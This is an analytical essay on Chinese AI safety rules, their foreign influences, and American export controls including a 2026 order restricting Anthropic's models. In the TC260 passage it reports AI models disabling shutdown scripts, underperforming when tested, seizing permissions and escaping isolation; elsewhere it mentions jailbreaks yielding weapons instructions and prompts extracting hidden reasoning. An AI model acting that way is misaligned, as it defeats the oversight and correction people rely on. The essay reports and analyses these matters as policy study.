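The demands in the London statement have the closest official parallels. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order setting up reviews of frontier models' hacking abilities before release. In September, Bessent wanted shared procedures for uncontrollable agents and for cyber and biological weapons in private hands, which closely matches the London statement. Mythos explains both the order and Bessent's position at least as well as the statement does. The governments also chose opposite means from those in the statement. The American reviews are voluntary, and shortly before the September talks China joined the United States in signing the Carolina Principles, an agreement meant to discourage new laws specific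 to AI.

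## Frontier-safety rules in China and where they came from

China's first rules for chatbots, issued in 2023, dealt mainly with the content that models could generate. In September 2026, a national standards committee warned developers about models that deceive their testers. Chinese scientists discussed such dangers with foreign colleagues during those three years, so the change is the most direct test in AI of whether such exchanges shape norms. But Chinese officials could also read foreign research themselves, and several alarming incidents gave them reasons to act without prompting from scientists.

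### New pledges, institutions and guidelines

In December 2024 an industry alliance announced that 17 Chinese companies had agreed to AI safety commitments. Concordia AI lists Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, DeepSeek and Zhipu among them. The pledge therefore covered far more of the industry than the Seoul commitments, which Zhipu had joined that May. The companies promised to advance research on frontier safety and to take "appropriate safety measures" for open-source projects, but set no deadlines.

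The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) was founded in February 2025. The Carnegie Endowment gives that date, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that leading Chinese institutions launched the association at the AI Action Summit in Paris. MIRI puts the founding in June 2025, but it also cites a Carnegie study of CnAISDA published that month, so it may have confused the two dates. CnAISDA presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and others had already set up. It is a network of existing organisations, and its leaders include Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Its English name puts safety before development, but its Chinese name, roughly "research network for AI development and safety", reverses the order.

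The most detailed official text comes from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. TC260 published a governance framework in September 2024 and has revised it each September since. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns, in the section on model safety, that a model may break rules to finish a task, take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, hide its abilities and refuse instructions. The preface adds that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, and that people may fail to foresee or control where this leads.

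The main Chinese texts differ in legal force:

| Text | Date | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures for Generative AI Services | July 2023 | Binding on companies that offer AI services to the public in mainland China |
| Safety commitments by 17 companies | December 2024 | Voluntary |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI risk framework | July 2025 | Voluntary |
| Cybersecurity incident reporting measures | 2025 | Binding, but companies report to the authorities and need not tell the public |
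| Guidelines on AI agents from three government bodies | May 2026 | Government policy |
| TC260's Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | Guidance |
| National standard on AI agent safety | Still in drafting | Mandatory once adopted |

Guidance can still put pressure on companies. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, told CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can use Framework 3.0 as a yardstick when they supervise a company.

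The strictest binding duties apply before a company launches a public chatbot or image generator. The company must test the model against a bank of questions on matters such as discrimination, commercial violations and content contrary to "core socialist values". It must also give regulators access and get approval from both provincial and national authorities. By the end of 2024, 302 systems had registered, according to Concordia AI. Poe Zhao pointed out in The Indian Express that releasing a model's weights may not count as serving the public, so a developer that only releases weights might escape these duties.

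### What developers study and publish

Concordia AI keeps a database of papers on frontier safety by Chinese institutions. It found about seven a month in 2023 and 18 a month in 2024, and thought at the time that interest might have levelled off. Its 2026 report recorded the rise of roughly 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026. Concordia AI also counts research groups with at least one member who has been what it calls the anchor author of three or more such papers. The number of these groups rose from 11 to 24 between May and December 2024.

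Because these are counts rather than shares, they do not show that safety research grew faster than other AI research in China. Many of the papers are about alignment and robustness, which includes stopping users from using prompts to get around a chatbot's safeguards. Companies need this work to comply with content rules as well as to prevent catastrophes.

Concordia AI's finding that half of ten leading developers had reported safety results is much higher than the rate SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, found by counting models. SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6 percent, and for only nine at or before launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The findings are compatible because Concordia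 AI counts any developer that published a result for even one model, whereas SemiAnalysis's rate is a share of all models, including those from years when few developers anywhere published such tests. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies.

There are more recent signs that companies are changing their practices. In September and October 2026, Concordia AI covered a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance and curbs on offensive hacking in Moonshot's Kimi models. The scientists who met in London in April had asked for delayed releases, but Zhipu also had a commercial example to follow, because Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos.

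### Three ideas traced

China's ambassador to the United Nations raised loss of control before the scientists' dialogues began, warning in the July 2023 "stop button" speech that AI could become a "runaway wild horse". In February 2024 TC260 issued a technical document on testing chatbots, which mentioned deception and self-replication among its "long-term risks", according to Concordia AI. The scientists agreed on their red lines in Beijing a month later, so their statement cannot have been the document's source. Possible sources include the Oxford meeting and the Bletchley summit, both in late 2023, and many foreign papers.

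TC260 gave a fuller description that September, in the first version of its framework. TC260 could not rule out that a future AI would obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, compares this with the 2025 version, which added a sudden "leap" in intelligence as the starting point. The red lines agreed in Beijing also covered self-copying and the pursuit of power, but not self-awareness. If the drafters had worked from the scientists' statement, they would probably have kept closer to its list.

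Foreign developers described the danger in drier terms. *Safety Security Framework* (August 2025) defines loss of control as people no longer being able to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". TC260 moved closer to this language in 2026. Framework 3.0 discusses whether operators can control and interrupt a model and whether safety tests still work, all of which engineers can measure. By then, however, many published texts used similar terms.

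Capability thresholds have a clearer foreign origin. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* defines them as the points at which specific abilities would pose severe risk and require new safeguards. Anthropic published such a policy in 2023, and Google DeepMind (2025) dates the first version of its policy to 2024. Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory proposed red and yellow lines in July 2024, and the laboratory published its framework a year later. METR's list of twelve developers with such policies includes a South Korean and an Emirati company but no Chinese one.

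Chinese regulators have not adopted capability thresholds either. TC260 grades risks by where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. The intelligence criterion comes close to a capability threshold, but SemiAnalysis found no mandatory requirement that begins when a model reaches a certain level of ability. The idea reached a laboratory whose researchers had met its foreign advocates, but it did not become a binding rule.

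The passage on deceiving evaluators is unusual because TC260 indicates where it got the idea. A box in Framework 3.0 cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, or deliberately performed worse after detecting that they were being tested. It also cites models that broke out of isolation to improve their test scores and then entered real systems outside, which closely resembles the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, warned about the same behaviour on 1 September, two weeks before the framework came out, according to The Standard's version of the Reuters report. Officials could have written the passage from news reports alone.

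### Contact, reading, incidents and ambition

The best evidence for personal contact is committee membership. Zhou chairs TC260's working group on AI safety, which first met on 31 March 2026. At that meeting he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to recognise each other's test results, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Zhou's laboratory had taken part in both the Venice and the Singapore exchanges, so ideas from them could easily reach the people who write standards. But TC260 had already published two versions of its framework before the group first met. The group's four vice-chairs come from state bodies, including the national cybersecurity emergency centre and a police research institute, and have their own concerns.

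Reading international work explains the content of the Chinese texts at least as well as direct contact does. Liu and Yuan (2026) of Fudan University summarised the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) for Chinese readers in February 2026, the month it appeared. Colville, in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, reports that Communist Party officials have been studying international theories of catastrophic risk from AI. Reading and contact are hard to separate, though, because Chinese and foreign experts, including Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, produced the safety report together.

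Domestic politics and security scares explain the timing of the government's actions better than foreign meetings do. In July 2024 a Party plenum, a meeting that sets national goals about every five years, called for oversight systems to ensure AI safety. TC260 published its first framework two months later. In spring 2026 the security services became alarmed about OpenClaw, a popular AI agent. The Ministry of State Security issued a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", a phrase that drew more than a million views on one social network, according to Concordia AI. TC260 then drafted a guide to installing, using and removing such agents safely. In May the internet regulator, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued their guidelines, which name "operational loss of control" as a risk.

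An analyst interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* gives a similar account, attributing the change in the government's thinking largely to advances in the technology, and then to groups inside China that raised the issue and gained some influence with leaders. Those groups have little money of their own. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem* describes rules on philanthropy that make it hard to fund independent organisations, which leaves the government to lead. A foreign idea may therefore circulate among Chinese researchers for years and change little until an agency has a use for it.

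China presents these texts the way it does mostly because it wants to lead global rule-making. TC260 published Framework 3.0 in Chinese and English on 14 September, nine days before Xi's state visit to Washington began. The next day a foreign ministry spokesman cited it when asked about warnings from American AI researchers, according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). The framework also promotes the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China founded. But if China had only wanted to look responsible, it could have published general principles without describing how a model might cheat in a test.

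The same rivalry gives officials a reason to hide foreign influence. When American AI executives called for slower development that September, the state newspaper China Daily called it a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. In that atmosphere, an official who had learned something from an American scientist would be unlikely to say so publicly. Chinese texts don't credit the dialogues, but that is therefore only weak evidence that the dialogues had no influence.

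Foreign publications and incidents probably account for most of the new official language. Personal contact seems to have mattered more at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which adopted a demanding foreign idea before any Chinese rule required it. Concordia AI helped write the laboratory's framework and takes part in the dialogues, but it also supplies many of the figures on Chinese progress. Its counts are useful, but someone with no stake in the result should repeat them.

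### Controlling models or controlling content

Observers at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai in July 2026 disagreed about how far official thinking had moved. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) collects their impressions. Alvin Wang Graylin found that regulators still focused mainly on information security and content. People close to the regulators told Graylin that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. Developers treated safety as compliance and largely left loss of control out of their priorities, though some safety institutions were paying more attention to it.

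Paul Triolo left the same conference convinced that thinking had evolved a great deal since 2025. A leading safety researcher joked to him that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me". Triolo was especially impressed by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which tests models and agents throughout their development. But the laboratory also builds its own models, and Triolo saw little public evidence that it can demand access to other developers' models before release.

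Both accounts can be true if the change has reached research institutes and speeches but not the officials who approve chatbots. Other evidence supports this reading. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that advanced AI might escape control but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. The ranking predates the 2026 incidents and may have changed since.

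Strict content rules have not always produced strong safeguards against other kinds of misuse. In 2025, testers for China Media Project's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* used a simple trick to get DeepSeek-R1 and an Alibaba model to give accurate instructions for making anthrax and explosives. The same trick had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier, before OpenAI blocked it. A company that focuses on blocking politically sensitive answers may pass the official tests and still leave such gaps.

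China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that talk of common ground can hide different aims, because the Party's political goals remain central to its plans for AI. For example, an American safety researcher would probably take "controllable" to mean that people can stop or correct a model. Framework 3.0 uses the word in that sense when it discusses models that resist shutdown. But the same section also treats a model that produces illegal information as a safety failure, and illegal information in China includes some political speech. In Chinese technology policy, "controllable" also often describes a supply chain that foreigners cannot interrupt, and TC260 lists foreign export controls as a safety risk because they can cut off supplies of chips and software.

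These meanings overlap enough for some joint work. Engineers in both countries could agree on a test of whether an agent stops when a person tells it to, whatever their governments think about censorship. They would find it harder to agree on a general promise to keep AI "safe and controllable".

### Chinese influence abroad

China has also tried to shape how other countries govern AI. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization. They included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan but no major Western democracy. Graylin describes the organization as mainly an effort to build infrastructure and skills in developing countries, so it may spread Chinese systems sooner than Chinese safety rules. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Chinese government research academy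 also launched an initiative in Geneva that month to pool methods and resources for testing models.

There is less evidence that Western governments have borrowed from Chinese rules. Chinese regulators have required access to public chatbots before launch since 2023, and in an order of June 2026 President Trump asked American developers to provide up to 30 days of such access voluntarily. These measures resemble each other at least as closely as some of the scientists' statements resemble Chinese texts, but nobody has shown that the American drafters drew on Chinese rules, and the alarm over Mythos is enough to explain the order. China's planned standard on agent safety may have more influence abroad. Brian Tse of Concordia AI told Reuters that it would be the first mandatory one in the world, which would give other governments a text to copy or criticize.

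Chinese developers probably have more influence abroad through the models they give away. According to the Trivium China Podcast, roughly 70 percent of the derivative models on Hugging Face (those adapted from an existing model) are now based on a Chinese one. A small company in Jakarta or Berlin that builds on such a model starts with whatever safeguards the Chinese developer included, and may never read a Chinese framework or meet anyone who wrote one.

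## American export controls and the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered the company to obtain a licence before letting any foreign national use either model. The order applied to foreigners anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States. Lutnick sent it as a private letter and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company shut both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

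Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are versions of the same model. Fable 5 had stronger safeguards and was on general sale, while only selected cybersecurity partners could use Mythos 5. The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards and feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would exploit the models. Anthropic complied with the order but objected, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), that applying the same standard across the industry would halt nearly every new release.

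On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that Fable 5 stayed under the order and that Lutnick could change the list at any time. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the order, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Anthropic had promised to give the government earlier access to new models and to report serious ways around their safeguards quickly.

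The order was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. It matters for scientific exchange because Lutnick treated typing a question into a model as exporting technology. On that view, a safety researcher from Toronto or Beijing may need a licence to study a model.

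### A letter to one company

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually controls exports through public lists of the goods, software and technology that need a licence, and of the countries and organisations to which the limits apply. BIS can act more quickly by sending an is-informed letter, which tells one company in confidence that a named export now needs a licence, effective immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, and that public rules often followed.

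This faster process involves less scrutiny. The departments of State, Defense and Energy review ordinary licence applications, but Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that this letter had needed no such review. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that officials were making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. S&P Global (2026) also reports that Kessler said companies now knew BIS had tools to limit the spread of their models if they stayed out of the government's voluntary reviews.

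Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers, lets Commerce require a licence when an export might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought the concern about military intelligence had some factual basis, given the models' reported capabilities. But the requirement applied worldwide, so even a Canadian engineer in San Francisco needed a licence, and the firm knew of no precedent for a requirement that broad on these grounds.

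### Whether using a model is an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export as sending an item out of the United States, or releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. Someone who uses Fable 5 from abroad receives its answers but not its code or its weights, which stay on a server. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that calling this a release of the model's technology is "a considerable stretch".

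BIS's past opinions support that conclusion. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it advised that people who run software remotely do not receive an export as long as no technology or source code passes to them. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote use. House members would have had little need for the bill if they thought BIS already had that power, and the bill had not become law when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

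The government could reply that the answers themselves are exports. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and some hacking tools are controlled items. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that an answer which helps someone build or use such a tool could therefore count as technology. This is probably the government's best argument, but it more easily justifies blocking those answers than blocking the whole model. As Harvard Law Review points out, Lutnick's letter also named the models without specifying which controlled items their answers would help anyone make.

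Officials could also argue that access to a model amounts to a slow transfer of it through distillation. Harvard Law Review compares this with ordinary software. The deemed export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a machine runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes recover the source code from it. If that possibility does not make object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why distillation should make a model's answers one. The comparison is a fair reading of the rules, though distillation is probably much easier to do at scale.

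An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, so a court may never rule on that argument.

### What the ordinary rules allow

Few exchanges will ever involve a letter from the commerce secretary, but the Export Administration Regulations also cover what people tell each other in any exchange. Under *15 C.F.R. § 734.15*, a person releases technology by letting a foreigner inspect an item that reveals it, or by passing it on in speech or writing, in the United States or abroad. Inside the United States, this is a deemed export to the foreigner's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. If an American passes the same technology to a Chinese researcher in Singapore, the regulations treat it as a deemed re-export to China.

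Two exceptions keep most science out of the licensing system. Section 734.7 excludes published information, such as anything freely available online or presented at a conference that the interested public can attend. It also excludes manuscripts that authors send to journals, other researchers or the organisers of open conferences, intending to publish them. Section 734.8 excludes technology arising from fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish it and have accepted no commercial or security restrictions. The Bureau of Industry and Security confirms that this exception covers collaboration with a university on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations subject to special licensing, as long as the work stays within fundamental research.

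The research exception covers what a project produces, but a note in the bureau's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* excludes controlled technology supplied for the research. For example, if a company lends a university a confidential model for an open study, the university may be free to share its findings with a Chinese visitor but not the model's weights.

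Technology that falls under the regulations needs a licence only in some cases, depending on whether it is on the control list, who will receive it and what they will do with it. An American can usually explain ordinary unpublished software methods to a Chinese engineer without a licence, unless the engineer works for a listed organisation or the methods will be put to a prohibited military use. Sanctions are a separate body of law with their own exceptions.

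In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put the unpublished weights of the most advanced models on the export control list. In May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it would have stifled American innovation. Harvard Law Review treats the rule as rescinded, while Mayer Brown describes a policy of not enforcing it, and Chris McGuire, a former White House technology official, told ChinaTalk much the same. Either way, by June 2026 the government had no working public rule on which models needed a licence, which may be why Lutnick used a private letter.

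### Soviet visitors and the research exception

The research exception grew out of a dispute over Soviet scientists. In February 1980, weeks after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, American officials warned the organisers of a Santa Barbara conference on bubble memory, a type of computer storage, that letting Soviet-bloc scientists attend could amount to an unlicensed export. The organisers withdrew the invitations. The presidents of five leading universities protested in 1981 against applying export rules to teaching and research, and Stanford objected when the State Department wanted to limit what a visiting Soviet robotics specialist could see. In August 1982, authors withdrew more than 100 papers from an optics conference in San Diego after the Defense Department raised concerns about who would hear them.

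The National Academy of Sciences set up a panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, to find out how much damage open science was doing. Its members received classified briefings. *Scientific Communication and National Security*, the panel's September 1982 report, found that the Soviet Union had acquired a great deal of American technology with military uses, but that universities and open scientific communication had contributed very little of it.

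Corson's panel recommended leaving most university research open and classifying the small part that needed secrecy. It accepted lighter restrictions, such as keeping Soviet-bloc visitors off a particular project, only in a few grey areas that met four conditions. The field had to be moving quickly from basic science to application. The technology had to have a direct military use, or a dual use that involved production methods. Transferring it had to give the Soviet Union a significant near-term military benefit. Finally, the United States had to be the only source, or share the knowledge only with friendly countries that guarded it equally well.

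Much frontier AI research would meet the first condition, and some would meet the second and third. Most safety research could not easily meet the fourth, because Chinese laboratories publish their own work and release the weights of strong models. An American company's unpublished methods for training its best model would meet it more easily.

President Reagan adopted a simpler version on 21 September 1985 in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). The directive, which is still in force, says that the results of fundamental research remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If the government wants to keep federally funded research secret for security reasons, it must classify the research, unless a statute provides otherwise. Section 734.8 turns this policy into an export rule.

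The government has left that rule in place but has begun to restrict research through its funding of universities. Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026) describes the change. The National Science Foundation now restricts awards to people and institutions connected with foreign recruitment programmes that the government considers malign. In early 2026 the Defense Department announced stronger security measures for the fundamental research it supports. A bill before Congress would bar federal funding for fundamental research with any Chinese university that does defence-related work. Congress dropped another proposal, which would have made universities track some Pentagon-funded researchers after they left.

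Such conditions can also change how export law applies to a project. Berkeley Lab, a government research laboratory, tells its staff that they lose the research exception if a sponsor must approve their publications or they accept limits on team members' citizenship. A funder who bars Chinese nationals from a project as a precaution may therefore expose the remaining foreign members, including Canadians and Germans, to licensing rules that would not otherwise apply.

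### A workshop in Singapore

A hypothetical meeting shows how the rules work together. Two researchers from an American AI company fly to Singapore for a private safety workshop with colleagues from Chinese universities, none of which is on the Entity List. They present a published paper, discuss unpublished test results, let their Chinese colleagues try a model over the internet, and spend an afternoon teaching them how to detect deception.

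| Activity | Position under the regulations | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Published paper | Outside the regulations (§ 734.7) | The speaker adds confidential details |
| Unpublished test results | Outside if they come from unrestricted research meant for publication (§ 734.8); otherwise a release (§ 734.15) | A licence may be necessary if the results contain listed technology |
| Live access to a model on an American server | Not an export, according to the BIS opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 | An is-informed letter, or a transfer of the weights |
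| Hands-on training | Outside if it relies on public tools and methods; a release if it reveals confidential technology or source code | The trainers switch to the company's internal tools |

The test results are the hardest to classify. If the company plans to publish them in three months and nobody else can veto the paper, the research exception probably applies. If the company means to keep them secret, researchers who share them are releasing its technology to Chinese nationals. Even then, the control list is unlikely to cover a table of how often a model gave deceptive answers in tests, though it might well cover a transcript with instructions for producing a dangerous virus.

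A closed workshop also lacks the protection of § 734.7, which covers talks at meetings that the interested public can attend. The speakers would have to rely on the research exception or stick to what they have already published.

On the traditional reading, live access is among the easiest of the four to justify because the model never leaves the server, although it looks the most sensitive. Between 12 and 30 June 2026, however, the same demonstration with Fable 5 would have needed a licence, even for British or Singaporean colleagues. If the Americans instead brought the model's unpublished weights on a hard drive, they would be exporting them as soon as they left the United States, even if nobody else had access to the drive. The company's own terms may also bar users in China, even where export law permits access.

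In the training session, the risk comes from audience questions. Trainers can safely teach a published method with public code, but if a participant asks why the method works badly on large models, an honest answer may draw on the company's unpublished experiments. SLAC's *Deemed Export*, guidance from a national laboratory at Stanford, lists hands-on training as a form of release when it conveys technology for using controlled equipment. A company would be wise to decide beforehand which questions its staff may answer.

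### Testing for biological weapons

These rules can also obstruct safety work between allies. In December 2025, Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel argued in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that American AI companies risk breaking the law when they test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon. Testers ask a model to design pathogens or draft laboratory procedures, then record what it gets right. Their prompts, the model's answers and the resulting reports may contain controlled information, and many of the best biosecurity experts are foreign.

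Two sets of regulations may apply. Under the Export Administration Regulations, the Commerce Department controls unpublished information on how to produce agents such as Nipah virus and ricin. But companies can share some of it without a licence with nationals of countries in the Australia Group, whose 43 members cooperate against chemical and biological weapons. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) are stricter. They cover agents modified for military purposes, and their exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia exclude biological agents. An American may need the State Department's permission before telling a British colleague in Palo Alto how a model suggested weaponising anthrax.

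A licence can take a month or more, but companies often want to finish their tests within weeks. Bloomfield and colleagues fear that companies will drop foreign experts or test less. Americans may also hesitate, because a separate rule forbids them to assist the design of biological weapons anywhere in the world, and BIS has not said clearly that a good-faith test is lawful. In October 2025 OpenAI told the White House that export controls were among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" and asked for a general authorisation.

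The legal problem is plausible, and OpenAI's complaint shows that at least one developer takes it seriously. But Bloomfield and colleagues do not cite a test that the rules delayed or weakened, so it is hard to judge how much protection has been lost. They acknowledge that the same rules give companies a reason to test, since a developer could be liable if its public model gave controlled information to foreigners. Rozenshtein saw a similar problem at Anthropic in June, when a control on the weights could have shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the model. The UK AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, and its foreign staff would have needed a licence to repeat those tests while the order lasted.

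Bloomfield and colleagues want BIS and the State Department to publish guidance, speed up licences for testing, and exempt approved organisations that screen their staff and keep records. They suggest limiting the exemption to people from low-risk countries. The exemption would help a company work with a Swiss or British virologist but would do little for an exchange with Chinese biosecurity experts, who would still need case-by-case approval for anything controlled.

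### The case for restriction

William Reinsch, who formerly ran export administration at the Commerce Department, wrote about the June order in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*. He takes leakage seriously mainly because the United States now has a capable competitor close behind it. Leaked technology made little difference when no hostile country was near the American level, but China's AI companies are close enough to use what they obtain within months. A government also cannot take back knowledge once it has spread.

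The strongest evidence of such leakage concerns distillation. In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each disclosed attempts by Chinese companies to extract their models' abilities. According to Toner's (2026) Senate testimony, the most detailed report came from Anthropic, which accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach in ordinary work, and this helps explain why such accounts are difficult to spot.

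On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory that also named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's international name). The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* recounts the accusations company by company. The agencies said that Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (fragments of text) from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. They described false accounts, resellers that hide where requests come from, and prompts designed to make a model write out reasoning its developer meant to hide. When a developer blocked one route, the operators switched automatically to another. The agencies also said that DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million for training left out the cost of data it had obtained in this way.

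The United States also claims that distillation improves China's military and hacking abilities, according to *US accuses Chinese AI firms of 'malicious' copying of AI technology* (Rozen and Vicens, 2026). Reuters had reported on 31 July that Chinese military researchers used outputs from leading American models to train Chinese systems. Distillation may also spread abilities without the protections around them. The original developer's monitoring does not cover a copied model, and the company that copied it may publish the weights, after which nobody can shut the model down.

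Supporters of restriction can fairly conclude that voluntary measures have failed, because companies had blocked users in China, banned accounts and added prohibitions to their terms, yet the extraction apparently continued. If a foreign military could turn a new model into a weapon, waiting a year for a public rule would be reckless. An is-informed letter at least stops the spread while officials find out how serious the danger is.

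Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, called the accusations false and attributed China's progress to self-reliance. The commerce ministry called them groundless but also defended distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies use too, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). The ministry threatened to retaliate if Washington punished Chinese companies. Distillation is common, but that does not answer the charge of using fraudulent accounts and disguised traffic.

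The basic accusation is credible because three American developers each reported such attempts. It is less clear how much the Chinese models owe to distillation. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes the agencies as calling it "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. A developer can tell from its server logs what a company took, but not how good that company's model would have been otherwise. The agencies also said that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5 to train its Kimi models. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, Fable 5 had been on general sale for less than three weeks in all, so it probably contributed only to the last stage of training. The agencies' only claim about the Chinese government was that it was "likely" aware of the campaigns.

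Reinsch doubts that strict controls would solve the problem, because they also push customers towards foreign suppliers and give other countries a reason to develop their own technology. Reinsch's examples include night-vision equipment, communications satellites and semiconductors. In the June dispute, Anthropic said that a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7, already had the ability that had alarmed officials in Fable 5. If so, the order kept that ability from law-abiding users of Fable 5, although anyone could still get it by using Kimi K2.7.

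### How much leaks through meetings

No public measurement seems to compare meetings with products, theft and hiring as ways for AI capability to reach China. Leakage through products is the best documented, partly because servers record every request, but it may still be underestimated. According to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), foreign developers have also bought logs of conversations that legitimate users had with American models. The American developer sees nothing unusual in these cases because the requests came from real customers.

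Theft is rarer in the public record, but a single case can reveal far more. A thief who took a model's weights would have the whole model, which no amount of questioning the model could provide. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with copying more than 500 confidential files on the chips and software Google uses for AI, while secretly working with two companies in China. Successful thefts may stay secret, so the number of prosecutions is a poor guide to the number of thefts.

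Hiring is mostly legal and probably transfers more tacit knowledge than any other channel. Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and worked in AI laboratories at Google and Facebook. An engineer who spends three years at an American laboratory learns which experiments failed and how the team fixed a training run that went wrong. Confidentiality agreements protect documents better than this kind of judgement. But it is hard to tell how much such people learned from secret work and how much they would have learned at any good university.

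Meetings leave much less evidence. According to CyberScoop and The Next Web, the American agencies' published description of distillation covers accounts and internet traffic but does not mention conferences. StepFun and Zhipu are among the few developers whose staff signed the scientists' joint statements on AI safety, but nobody has produced evidence that either company learned anything useful for distillation at those meetings. A company that can question GPT-5.5 millions of times has little reason to ask an American professor about it at a meeting. If the accusations are true, though, contact with Western scientists did not persuade the two companies to respect American developers' terms.

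The lack of evidence is only partly reassuring, because conversations leave no log. A researcher who mentions that a promising training method fails on very large models could save a rival weeks of computing time without sharing a file. The danger depends heavily on who attends and whether they discuss unpublished work.

Corson's panel had better evidence on the Soviet Union than the public has on China, and it found that open scientific exchange was a minor source of losses. The same is probably true of AI safety meetings today, because companies need to disclose little at them and already expose a lot through their products. The panel's finding does not fully apply to AI, because AI research reaches the market faster than most physics did in 1982, and many leading AI researchers work for companies instead of universities.

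American export law does not match this pattern well. An engineer may need a licence to explain an unpublished method to one Chinese researcher in Singapore, but under BIS's older opinions, a Chinese company that sends millions of questions to an American model receives no export. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clearer power over such access, though a company using 24,000 false accounts would presumably not apply for a licence.

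## The NeurIPS sanctions rule and China's travel approvals

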